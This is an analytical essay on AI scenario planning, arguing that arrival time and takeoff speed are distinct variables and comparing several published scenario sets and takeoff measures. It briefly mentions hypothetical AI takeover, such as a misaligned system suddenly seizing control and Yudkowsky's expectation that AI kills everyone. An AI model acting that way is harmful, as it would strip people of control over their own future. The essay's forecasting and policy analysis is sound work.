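# Arrival Time and Takeoff Speed as Separate Variables in AI Scenario Sets

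## Arrival time, takeoff speed and how scenario sets are made

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive or how it will develop afterwards, so governments, companies and research groups that want to prepare for it often write scenario sets. A scenario set is a handful of contrasting accounts of the future, designed together so that planners can test one plan against all of them.

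Any such set must include assumptions about two quantities. Arrival time is the date at which AI first reaches some stated milestone. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from that milestone to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A person can hold a firm view on takeoff speed without holding one on arrival time. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, expected superintelligence shortly after human-level machine intelligence but had no strong opinion on how long human-level intelligence would take. Many scenario sets nonetheless combine both quantities into a single variable, the pace of progress, while others keep them separate.

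### Arrival needs a milestone

Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive requires a definition of arrival. One common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone it calls the Automated Coder, which is AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI developer. People can still disagree about whether a system meets a written definition. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the writer Dean Ball thought that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, more or less qualified. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed.

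The choice of definition matters more as the date gets closer. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, a threshold she admits is arbitrary. A weaker milestone is "adequacy", when AI can make any research progress at all without people, and a stronger one is "supremacy", when removing the people would speed the work up. Cotra guesses that adequacy in AI research is at most a couple of years off and that supremacy will follow about three years later. A forecaster can therefore put arrival before or after a cut-off such as 2030 by choosing a different milestone, without changing their view of the technology.

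A milestone defined by AI's effects involves two dates: when the system is developed and when it has those effects. Convergence Analysis, a research group that builds AI scenarios, uses transformative AI as its milestone and points out that such a system is developed before it transforms society. It has to be deployed first. Anyone who dates a scenario "transformative AI, 2030" should specify which date they mean.

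### Four ways to measure takeoff

Bostrom's measure is the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind the ranges is a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

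Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow as AI neared human level, first because success would attract money and then because the AI would start doing most of the work on itself. If recalcitrance holds steady or falls during that growth, intelligence rises quickly, so Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The measure has poorly defined endpoints. AI Impacts, another research group, notes that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous, and it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence has to be without naming something it can do.

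*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes about 23 years. A slow takeoff in this sense therefore includes several years in which AI has already transformed the economy but much larger effects are still to come.

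Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned this into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) treats ratios of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. His historical table has ratios between 2 and 3 for the four doublings from 1100 to 1913, and below 2 for every doubling since.

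An obvious weakness of output as a measure is that it may change last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects a very abrupt takeoff, made this point in Yudkowsky and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021). He mainly expected growth to stay around 5% a year until AI killed everyone, with no period of spectacular growth first. Davidson, who is far less pessimistic, also calls economic figures lagging indicators of what AI can do.

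That is one reason why Davidson's preferred measure concerns capability. It runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earn doing it. "Readily" means that adapting the work to the AI would be profitable and would take organisations less than a year if they made it a priority. Because they might not actually do so, Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff. The impact takeoff could be slower, if regulation spread the impact over decades after a quick rise in capability, or faster, if AI had almost no economic effect until a misaligned system suddenly seized control. Davidson concedes that nobody can straightforwardly measure the share of tasks today. Because the measure starts well before AGI, it gives longer durations than Bostrom's. Davidson's summary, *What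 a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gives a median of about three years from 20% to 100% and a best guess of under one year from AGI to superintelligence.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra proposes measuring takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average rate of progress over the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, the measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year then brings. On the fast view, physical technology changes very little while AI improves itself for some months, and then centuries' worth of progress arrives in months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs robots, factories and power plants, so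 progress accelerates more gradually, though the world is still unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat quicker research. Claims about such technologies are also disputed, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for harder thinking about what building them would take.

These measures can give different results for the same future. In one invented history, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2029 and all of them in January 2032, and superintelligence follows that September. Regulation and construction times hold back its use, so world output doubles between 2033 and 2037 and first doubles within a single year in 2039. Physical technology advances as much during 2033 as it used to in three years, and as much during 2036 as it used to in ten.

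| Measure | Reading of the invented history |
|---|---|
| AGI to superintelligence (Bostrom) | Eight months, "moderate" in Bostrom's ranges |
| Doublings of world output (Christiano) | Slow, since a four-year doubling comes first |
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks (Davidson) | Three years |
| Progress in physical technology (Cotra) | A climb over several years, close to the slow picture |

Someone worried about losing control of AI would plan around the eight months, while a finance ministry might reasonably care more about the four-year doubling. Both could describe the takeoff accurately and still disagree about whether it was fast.

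### A takeoff can be quick and smooth

Continuity is different from speed. A takeoff is continuous if capability rises without jumps, but the rise can still be very steep. Davidson, whose framework assumes continuous progress, still put about a 15% probability on takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks taking less than a year.

A commenter on Raemon's *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gave an example in which training the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations and training a superintelligence takes 10^34, a little over three times as many. Developers who smoothly increase the computation in their training runs by that factor each year would reach both thresholds within a year of each other. Because both numbers are so large, the first threshold might be decades away, in which case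 arrival would be late and takeoff would be short and smooth.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with a calculation that Christiano's economic test allows the same thing. The calculation assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total then rises from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output. Over those four years the total rose from 1.01 to 2, and ordinary growth in human output pushes that past a doubling. Because this four-year doubling came before the first one-year doubling, the test counts the takeoff as slow, even though AI went from about 1% of the economy to three-quarters of it in five years.

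We also can't infer much about how long takeoff lasts from the existence of precursors. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first critical nuclear pile, which was almost critical about an hour before it became critical.

### The trouble with "slow"

A "slow" takeoff may put AI ahead, at every date, of where a fast one would, even though "slow" usually suggests a later arrival. Christiano's essay argues this in a section called "Slower takeoff means faster progress", and its reasoning is sound as far as it goes. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems are already useful, so they start helping to build their successors early instead of only at the end. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives illustrative figures in which a coding assistant might do 1% of the work of creating the next AI, later systems 5% or 50%, and AGI all of it.

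Yudkowsky thought this was a misleading way to draw the comparison because the two sides don't agree on when superintelligence comes within reach. On Yudkowsky's graph, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later. Which graph is right is an empirical question, but the answer hardly matters for the vocabulary. Arrival time and takeoff speed need separate terms as long as a slow takeoff could finish first. For example, if AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence follows in 2034, that slow takeoff finishes about four years before a fast one in which AGI arrives in 2038 and superintelligence follows six months later.

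Raemon complained that the term "slow takeoff" had wasted a great deal of time on LessWrong and would predictably mislead policymakers into thinking they had longer to wait. Raemon recommended "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", but readers of the post did not settle on either pair. One objected that "smooth" leaves out the key variable, duration. Another observed that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and preferred to name a start, an end and a number. That seems the best suggestion, and it is the reason for giving takeoff speed as a duration. Another comment proposed quadrants, which scenario planners have used for decades, with rapid or gradual takeoff on one axis and soon or late onset on the other.

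### From uncertainties to stories

Scenario planning developed in military and corporate strategy after the Second World War, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Planners usually begin with a decision they face and list the forces that bear on it. Forces that would go much the same way in any plausible future become the background shared by every scenario. The rest are uncertainties, which planners rank by how much each would change the decision and how little anyone knows about it. They then turn the top-ranked uncertainties into axes by defining the two ends of each.

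A two-by-two grid crosses two axes to make four cells, each with its own scenario. It works well when all four scenarios could happen. If one end of the first axis rules out an end of the second, one cell is empty. If the two axes nearly always move together, only two of the scenarios are worth writing, and a single axis would be enough.

Morphological analysis handles more variables. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s, partly to list possible designs for jet engines. The analyst writes down several variables with a few values each, considers every combination, and strikes out the inconsistent ones. Five variables with three values each give 3^5 = 243 combinations. Checking these one by one would take too long, so the analyst compares values two at a time. There are ten pairs of variables, each with nine pairs of values, so this takes 90 judgements. Each rejected pair of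 values rules out 27 combinations.

That makes the method efficient but also sensitive to a bad judgement. An analyst who decides that late arrival cannot go with a slow takeoff removes 27 futures at once. Removing them is justified only if the two values cannot occur together. If they merely seldom do, that justifies giving the combination a lower probability but not removing it.

Whatever the method, scenario sets usually end with three to six stories. The number is limited because each story needs enough detail to test a plan against, and a board or a ministry has to keep all of them in mind at once. With only two, readers tend to see a good future and a bad one, and with many more than six they lose track of the differences. Adding a third two-way axis turns four cells into eight, so giving one uncertainty its own axis means leaving another out. Planners with five uncertainties to cover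 therefore have a practical reason to let one variable stand in for two.

### Where to draw the lines

A grid needs cut-offs. From here on, "early" means arrival by the end of 2030 and "late" means any time after that. "Fast" means one year or less from arrival to superintelligence, and "slow" means longer. With AGI as the milestone, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
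|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | AGI in June 2028, superintelligence in January 2029 | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2036 |
| Late arrival | AGI in June 2040, superintelligence in January 2041 | AGI in 2040, superintelligence in 2055 |

Both dividing lines are conventions. The end of 2030 has no special significance for AI, and takeoffs of eleven and thirteen months would call for much the same preparations, although they fall in different columns. Other authors define fast and slow differently. Bostrom calls much of what counts as fast here "moderate". Davidson's three years for AI to go from performing 20% of tasks to 100% is not evidence of a slow takeoff as defined here, because that period ends at AGI, where this definition starts.

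## The case for a single pace-of-progress variable

Several prominent AI scenario sets sort futures by the overall pace of AI progress, on one scale from slow to fast, instead of using a grid like this. Their designers have good practical reasons for this choice. For two of the sets, the designers have also published detailed accounts of how they chose their variables, so readers can trace how they handled takeoff speed.

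### The British government's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British government departments a shared baseline for planning. Its designers built five stories from six "critical uncertainties" and scored each story from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scores are relative to what the designers considered plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

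| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability axis runs from a low end, where "constraints slow progress" and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks, to a high end, where "progress accelerates" and AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. Both descriptions combine a rate of progress with a level of ability. Combining them causes no problem as long as every story starts in 2026 and ends in 2030, because faster average progress then means a higher level at the end. The five stories use only three of the capability scores, which correspond to trajectories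 in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off.

AI becomes superhuman only in Take-Off, where automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement and, from 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. It also does a large share of AI research, but with diminishing returns as computing power and good data run short. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, skilled people are still better than AI at strategy, negotiation and other open-ended work.

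The method goes back to 2023, when officials hurriedly prepared an earlier scenario set for that November's AI Safety Summit, consulting more than 70 experts. The set, later published as the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The designers used morphological analysis to cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. Under "capability", the designers already asked both what AI would be able to do and how quickly it would improve.

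The designers kept most of this for the 2026 edition. In response to peer reviewers' comments, they separated labour displacement from adoption and made it a sixth uncertainty, to avoid "conflating how widely AI is used with how it affects jobs". They also moved constraints such as computing power into the capability variable. Two scenarios in the earlier set had the top capability score, and the designers merged them into Take-Off because they overlapped.

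### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, tell five stories with two endings each, nearly all of which finish between 2028 and 2032. They plot the five on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development, but concede that these dimensions "are not precisely defined".

The two axes summarise a much longer process. The Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank where the researchers work, began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research. To find parameters with "causal independence", its team dropped those that mattered mainly through their effect on others ("upstream") and those that mostly followed from others ("downstream"). Nine remained, including whether AI agents can speed up AI research and development at least threefold, whether anyone knows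 how to align AI that people can no longer supervise accurately, and whether the major powers sign a binding safety agreement. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 2^9 = 512 combinations. The team struck out pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines.

One of the parameters they dropped was "discontinuous take-off", which they defined as a leading developer going from 50% automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. They classed it as upstream because it "mostly leads to a higher chance of misalignment", and alignment already had its own parameter.

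This is a fair reason to drop that parameter, but its definition is extreme. Takeoffs of six weeks and of twenty years both count as "no", so a designer could reject the parameter and still want to distinguish a one-year takeoff from an eight-year one. How long a takeoff lasts also affects more than alignment. In the team's own Diplomacy scenario, about four years pass between the AI incident that alarms governments and the treaty that sets up a licensing system. A takeoff of a few months would end before negotiations had properly started.

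Arrival time didn't become a parameter either, because the yes-or-no question about automated research didn't include a date. The team introduced speed when it wrote the stories year by year and added numbers. Computing power for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau scenario, 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Growth then slows in all five, most sharply in the Plateau and least in Take-off. Apart from adjustments for particular events, the scenario that starts fastest therefore stays fastest, and none starts slowly and speeds up later.

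The team's estimates of automated AI research follow a similar pattern. They use RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which the best AI scored 0.75 in 2024, and expect scores to level off at around 1.7. The score rises by 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios and by 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones. At 0.25 a year it reaches 1.7 in 2028, but at 0.1 a year it would take until 2034, about five years after the gradual scenarios end.

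### Other sets built on pace

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, an outlook for European decision-makers last updated in August 2026, distinguishes its scenarios only by the pace of progress. Its three projections for the next 36 months are a plateau (5% probability), continued pace (50%) and accelerated pace (45%). Only the accelerated projection includes feedback from AI into AI research or sudden jumps in ability. The institute calls the three projections mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, although it is unclear where a two-year plateau followed by a sudden jump would belong.

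In their OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible and decline to give probabilities. AGI and superintelligence are two variants of the accelerating scenario, so the set includes a future with AGI and no superintelligence, but only at the fastest pace.

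### Why one variable may be enough

The best argument for a single variable is that the scenarios have a fixed horizon, the end of 2030. By then the world will have no AGI, AGI without superintelligence, or both AGI and superintelligence. These outcomes have a natural order, and faster progress moves the world further along it. The three British trajectories roughly match them. If AGI hasn't arrived by the horizon, no takeoff has begun, so its eventual speed makes no difference to 2030. A department that only wants to know what AI will be able to do in that year can manage with one scale.

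The scale does not record how AI reached a given level of capability. If superintelligence exists in December 2030, AGI may have come four months earlier or three years earlier, and governments would have had very different amounts of time to react. This difference matters a good deal to anyone planning for the years before 2030 as well as for 2030 itself.

A scenario set also has room for only a few stories, so giving takeoff speed its own axis would probably mean dropping a contrast like the one between Slow Burn and Open Frontier. These two scenarios have the same capability score, but in Open Frontier anyone can download AI nearly as good as the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders. An official who works on cybercrime may well learn more from that contrast than from one about the number of months between AGI and superintelligence. The Centre for Future Generations faced the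 same limit and left out futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, partly to keep the set manageable, even though it considered them plausible.

A single pace-of-progress variable also suits the intended readers. The Government Office for Science writes for specialists and non-specialists in every department, and it wants them to work out what to monitor to tell which future is approaching. They can track from year to year whether AI progress is slowing or speeding up. Takeoff speed is much harder to track, because no one can measure it until takeoff begins, and it begins at a milestone that experts define differently. The office advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, since the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before AGI arrives.

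The argument from independence is less convincing. According to the office's glossary, axes should "be independent of each other". If arrival time and takeoff speed depended on all the same things, crossing them would mostly produce combinations that never happen. Whether they do is an empirical question, but the office's practice doesn't favour merging them. It lists many links among its six uncertainties. Higher capability, for example, tends to bring lower security, less cooperation between countries and more adoption, yet each of these has its own axis.

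Their treatment of labour displacement is the closest parallel. They say that large-scale displacement requires high adoption, but that high adoption can occur with little displacement, so they score the two separately. This helps distinguish Augmented Growth, which has 4 for adoption and 2 for displacement, from Transformation Economy, which has 5 and 4. Those would be very different countries to govern. Arrival and takeoff are related similarly. A takeoff can't start until AGI arrives, but its arrival doesn't determine how long the takeoff lasts.

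The office already has material for a split, since within capability it lists "generality and autonomy" separately from "automated AI R&D and self-improvement". Under generality, it says that AGI could come well after 2030 if current designs have fundamental limits, or before 2030 if current methods scale quickly enough. Under self-improvement, it describes a loop in which each generation of AI helps to train the next and each cycle is shorter than the last. A defender of the single axis can point out that arrival time and takeoff speed share a cause. Tasks whose results are hard to check, such as forming a good hypothesis, are an obstacle to both AGI and fully automated research, so a breakthrough there could bring arrival forward and shorten the takeoff. But one shared cause isn't enough to justify treating them as a single variable.

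### What a single pace implies

A simple calculation shows what a designer commits to by using one variable. Suppose that at the end of 2026 AGI is six years of progress away at today's pace, and superintelligence is three years of progress beyond AGI. Both figures are invented. Let *p* be a pace multiplier, so that *p* = 2 means progress at twice today's pace throughout. Then:

years until AGI = 6/*p*

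years from AGI to superintelligence = 3/*p*

The wait for AGI is always twice as long as the takeoff, whatever the value of *p*. Changing the pace lengthens or shortens both by the same factor.

| Pace *p* | AGI | Superintelligence | Takeoff | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | End of 2038 | End of 2044 | 6 years | Late and slow |
| 1 | End of 2032 | End of 2035 | 3 years | Late and slow |
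| 2 | End of 2029 | Mid-2031 | 18 months | Early and slow |
| 3 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | 1 year | Early and fast |
| 6 | End of 2027 | Mid-2028 | 6 months | Early and fast |

Arrival by the end of 2030 requires a pace of at least 1.5, and a takeoff of one year or less requires a pace of at least 3. A late and fast future would need a pace both below 1.5 and at least 3, so no setting of the variable can produce one.

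Different distances would rule out a different combination. If superintelligence were only six months of progress beyond AGI at today's pace, AGI would arrive at the end of 2032 and superintelligence in mid-2033, a late arrival with a fast takeoff. But any pace quick enough for an early arrival would shorten the takeoff to four months or less, so an early arrival with a slow takeoff would be impossible. The ratio of the two distances determines which combination is impossible, and scenario designers who use a single pace variable don't usually state that ratio.

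A single pace variable misses at least one of the four combinations of arrival time and takeoff speed, even if the pace changes within a scenario. No designer has promised a constant pace, and "accelerated" might mean that progress speeds up along the way, especially once AI does the research. The ratio then need not be 2 or stay the same between scenarios. But the limitation holds as long as a faster setting always brings both an earlier arrival and a shorter takeoff. The variable then can't cover both "early and slow" and "late and fast", because the early and slow future would need the faster setting for its earlier arrival and the slower setting for its longer takeoff.

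Using separate multipliers before and after AGI removes the problem. A pace of 0.5 before AGI and 6 afterwards puts AGI 12 years away, at the end of 2038, and superintelligence six months later, in mid-2039. That might happen if developers spent a decade looking for a missing idea and AI then automated research quickly. A pace of 2 before and 0.75 afterwards gives AGI in 3 years and superintelligence 4 years after that, at the end of 2033. That could happen as it does in Augmented Growth, where AI does much of the research but computing power and data hold it back. Both scenarios rely on assumptions no stranger than those already in the sets.

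### Which combinations the sets contain

Sorting the published scenarios into the four combinations takes some judgement, because their designers didn't write them with these cut-offs in mind.

| Combination | Government Office for Science | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | Take-Off | Take-off, close to the one-year line |
| Early and slow | None, unless AGI has a looser definition | Diplomacy, if arrival means superhuman coding |
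| Late and fast | No full story, only remarks on the 2030s | None |
| Late and slow | No full story, only remarks on the 2030s | None |

The British Take-Off scenario gives no date for AGI, so the exact length of its takeoff is unknown, but the rapid self-improvement driving it suggests that it is fast. The scenario's AI also falls slightly short of superintelligence as defined here, because it beats experts at virtually everything but by a large margin only in certain domains.

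In the Take-off scenario of Özcan and colleagues, a fictional company claims to have reached AGI at the end of 2027, though experts in the story disagree about whether it has. By the summer of 2028 AI research is almost fully automated, and a rival releases superintelligent agents around January 2029. That release comes about 13 months after the claim, just over the cutoff, but only about six months after the summer. The designers clearly intend this as their fast case, so it makes sense to classify it as fast.

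Transformation Economy is harder to place, because two common definitions of AGI put it in opposite corners of the grid. From 2029, its AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, which meets the office's glossary definition of AGI as human-level performance "across most cognitive tasks". Superintelligence hasn't followed by the end of 2030, so under this definition the scenario is early and slow. If AGI has to do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, it hasn't arrived by 2030. The designers add, in their outlook to 2040, that full automation of AI research could suddenly produce AI vastly better than experts, which would make the scenario late and fast.

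Augmented Growth has the same level of AI, but its designers expect the economy to grow by at most a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year, and they mention no leap to superintelligence. Under the looser definition of AGI, it is the clearest example in the British set of a future where AGI arrives early and takeoff is slow.

For Slow Burn, the designers warn that slower progress could leave institutions "surprised" by sudden breakthroughs later. Developers might, for instance, find a new design that overcomes the limits of current AI. Organisations would then either have had longer to prepare or be caught off guard. The designers give this case, a late arrival possibly with a fast takeoff, one paragraph. For Open Frontier, they expect more gradual improvement during the 2030s, with transformative AI possible within the decade, which is closer to a late arrival with a slow takeoff.

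In Diplomacy, superhuman AI coders appear in early 2029. In one ending, AI matches specialist scientists across most fields only in mid-2031, and in the other, treaty countries are still deciding in late 2032 how capable licensed AI may be. If arrival means superhuman coding, it comes early and the takeoff lasts more than two years, partly because the 2028 government response to the AI incident slows the growth of training runs. The other stories stop before arrival. The Plateau and Big AI end in 2029 without AGI, and in Arms Race a war or a truce intervenes in 2028, when projections suggest that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029.

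The British set has full stories for one of the four combinations of arrival time and takeoff speed under the stricter definition of AGI, and for two under the looser one. The European set has full stories for two at most. Neither set has a full story in which AGI arrives late and takeoff is fast.

The designers would probably reply that they left late arrival outside their period on purpose. This is a fair answer for the British set, since "late" here means after 2030 and a scenario that stops in 2030 can't include it. The empty cells are therefore not errors in the stories themselves. The office also revises its scenarios. The 2026 edition replaced work from 2023, and another could start from 2029 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Revision may be enough for policies that officials can change every few years, but it helps less with commitments that outlast the horizon, such as a power station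 or a pension system.

Another reply is that readers can build the missing futures themselves. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and that the world could move from one into another, so a planner could run Slow Burn to 2035 and then switch to Take-Off. The office also suggests testing plans against shocks, and a sudden breakthrough would be a good one to use. But a reader has to think of doing this, and the grouping into slowed, continued and taken-off progress barely suggests that the slow branch can lead to the fast one. In the office's own example of a department adapting the scenarios, the Department of Health and Social Care took high capability as its baseline and extended Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off further into the future. It did not include Slow Burn, the scenario that comes with the warning about later surprises.

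## The case for crossing arrival time with takeoff speed

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman (2023) described a two-by-two matrix in which AGI could come soon or far in the future, and takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. The essay gives no dates or durations for either axis, so readers have to choose their own cut-offs. Altman also said which of the four combinations many people at OpenAI thought safest, but a planner who disagrees with them can still use the grid. It requires only that each combination be possible, not that all four be equally likely.

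Elsewhere in the essay, published on OpenAI's site, Altman expected that even a transition that starts slowly would go quickly in its final stages. A grid with two columns can't record a change of speed, so the column depends on the takeoff's total duration. Four years of gradual improvement followed by three months of rapid change counts as a slow takeoff here, even if those last three months are what worries people.

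### People who agree on the date

Ajeya Cotra makes the best case for a second axis in Planned Obsolescence. A decade ago, people who argued about the dangers of AI were mostly arguing about when AGI would come. Some thought it was over a century away and others thought 20 years was plausible. Now even many people who aren't especially worried expect it within ten years, or five. The date can't explain why they still disagree so much about the danger. Cotra suspects that many of the less worried combine a very early AGI with a very long wait before AI transforms the physical world. (Some of them also mean something weaker by "AGI", which makes the wait look longer.)

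Cotra's graphs of the fast and slow views of physical technology all assume that AI can do all the intellectual work of science from mid-2028. Since the date is the same, the difference between the two views must come from takeoff. The slow line starts to climb before that date because physical automation is already under way.

Several policy disputes depend on how fast takeoff would be. If a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on all the others. That would be unlikely if six months of AI progress is worth only a few years of ordinary progress. Takeoff speed also affects the case for slowing down. If takeoff is fast, a pause might give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200. People who think AGI will only keep economic growth at 2%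 for a while longer, or add half a percentage point, would see little reason to slow down.

A scenario set with one pace variable can't represent this disagreement, because everyone who expects automated science in 2028 gets the same takeoff.

Cotra concedes in a footnote that a slower takeoff probably goes with a later arrival in reality, and that the graphs hold the date fixed only for illustration. This correlation is a reason not to treat the four combinations as equally likely, but it does little to weaken the case for two axes. Correlated variables can still be worth recording separately, as doctors do with height and weight.

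### Different causes and different evidence

Forecasters also need different methods for arrival time and takeoff speed. For 2025 and 2026, the writers of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the effects of AI on AI research begin to compound in the story, and the writers warn that these effects are much harder to predict. They published separate forecasts for timelines and takeoff.

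For the later period, AI 2027 relies mainly on a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027.

How long takeoff lasts depends on this multiplier and on how much research remains between AGI and superintelligence. Suppose that research would take ten years at the human pace. AI would finish it in 36.5 days with a constant multiplier of 100, or in three years and four months with a constant multiplier of 3. AGI could arrive on the same day in both cases, yet takeoff would be fast in the first and slow in the second. In practice the multiplier would change along the way, and nobody knows how much research remains. Someone who knew the exact date of AGI might still not know the multiplier or the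 amount of research left.

Once AGI exists, governments and companies can still pause development, share the technology or sabotage one another. Those decisions can lengthen or shorten the takeoff, but they come too late to change the arrival date.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reach a similar division by asking what experts disagree about. Staff at RAND, a research organisation, had language models draft most of the report, then checked and revised it. The report identifies three "cruxes", or questions whose answers would change people's forecasts: whether larger versions of current designs are enough for AGI, how quickly AI improves after it reaches human level at key tasks, and how quickly it spreads through the economy (diffusion).

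They suggest different evidence for each. To learn whether current designs are enough, they would watch training runs that cost $10 billion or more and see whether the resulting models can handle really new tasks. To learn about takeoff, they would track how much of the research at leading companies is done by AI, though they caution that more automation may only maintain the current pace of progress. Someone could therefore see evidence that scaling works and expect AGI sooner, but learn little about what happens next. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about *AI 2027*, arguing that reaching AGI soon doesn't imply a discontinuous path to superhuman AI and that even this scenario may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

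### Three designs that keep the variables apart

The least demanding way to separate arrival and takeoff is to list them separately. In a scenario planning guide written for Convergence Analysis, Katzke uses the term "strategic parameters" for features of the world that largely determine which policies are suitable. Katzke's examples are the time until transformative AI, the course of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe by technical means. Such a list commits a designer to very little because it leaves open which values go together, but anyone who merges two entries has to do so deliberately. Katzke adds that one actor may be able to change a condition that another has to accept, which seems true of takeoff. A health ministry has to take its speed as given, while the company that builds the first AGI might be able to slow it down.

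Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used morphological analysis to build a far larger model. It has 14 dimensions, four with four possible conditions and ten with three, which gives 4^4 × 3^10 = 15,116,544 combinations. The "timeline" dimension has three conditions: arrival in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, or in over 40. The "transition" dimension has four: a slow takeoff, two kinds of moderate takeoff and a fast one.

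The "timeline" dimension in Katzke's model records arrival dates, because the survey behind the model asked when developers would produce high-level general AI. Katzke's table of dimensions, however, describes "timeline" as the duration of the transition once AI is capable enough, which would make it a second measure of takeoff. The "transition" dimension isn't purely a measure of speed, since its two moderate takeoffs differ mainly in whether governments and companies see the change coming.

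The survey went to a mixed group, from machine-learning researchers to people on AI alignment forums. Kilian and colleagues received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each condition was and 42 for its impact on security and stability. The impact ratings favour an axis for takeoff. Respondents gave a fast takeoff 88 out of 100, the highest score of any condition, and a slow one 20. That gap of 68 points is the second largest in the model, behind only the gap between international cooperation and an AI arms race. For timeline, the gap between arrival in under 20 years and in over 40 is 44 points. If planners should give an axis to whatever would change the outcome most, these respondents would have put takeoff speed ahead of arrival time. They were also unsure which takeoff to expect, with likelihood ratings of 45 for fast and 33 for slow. (The ratings are separate scores and don't add up to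 100.)

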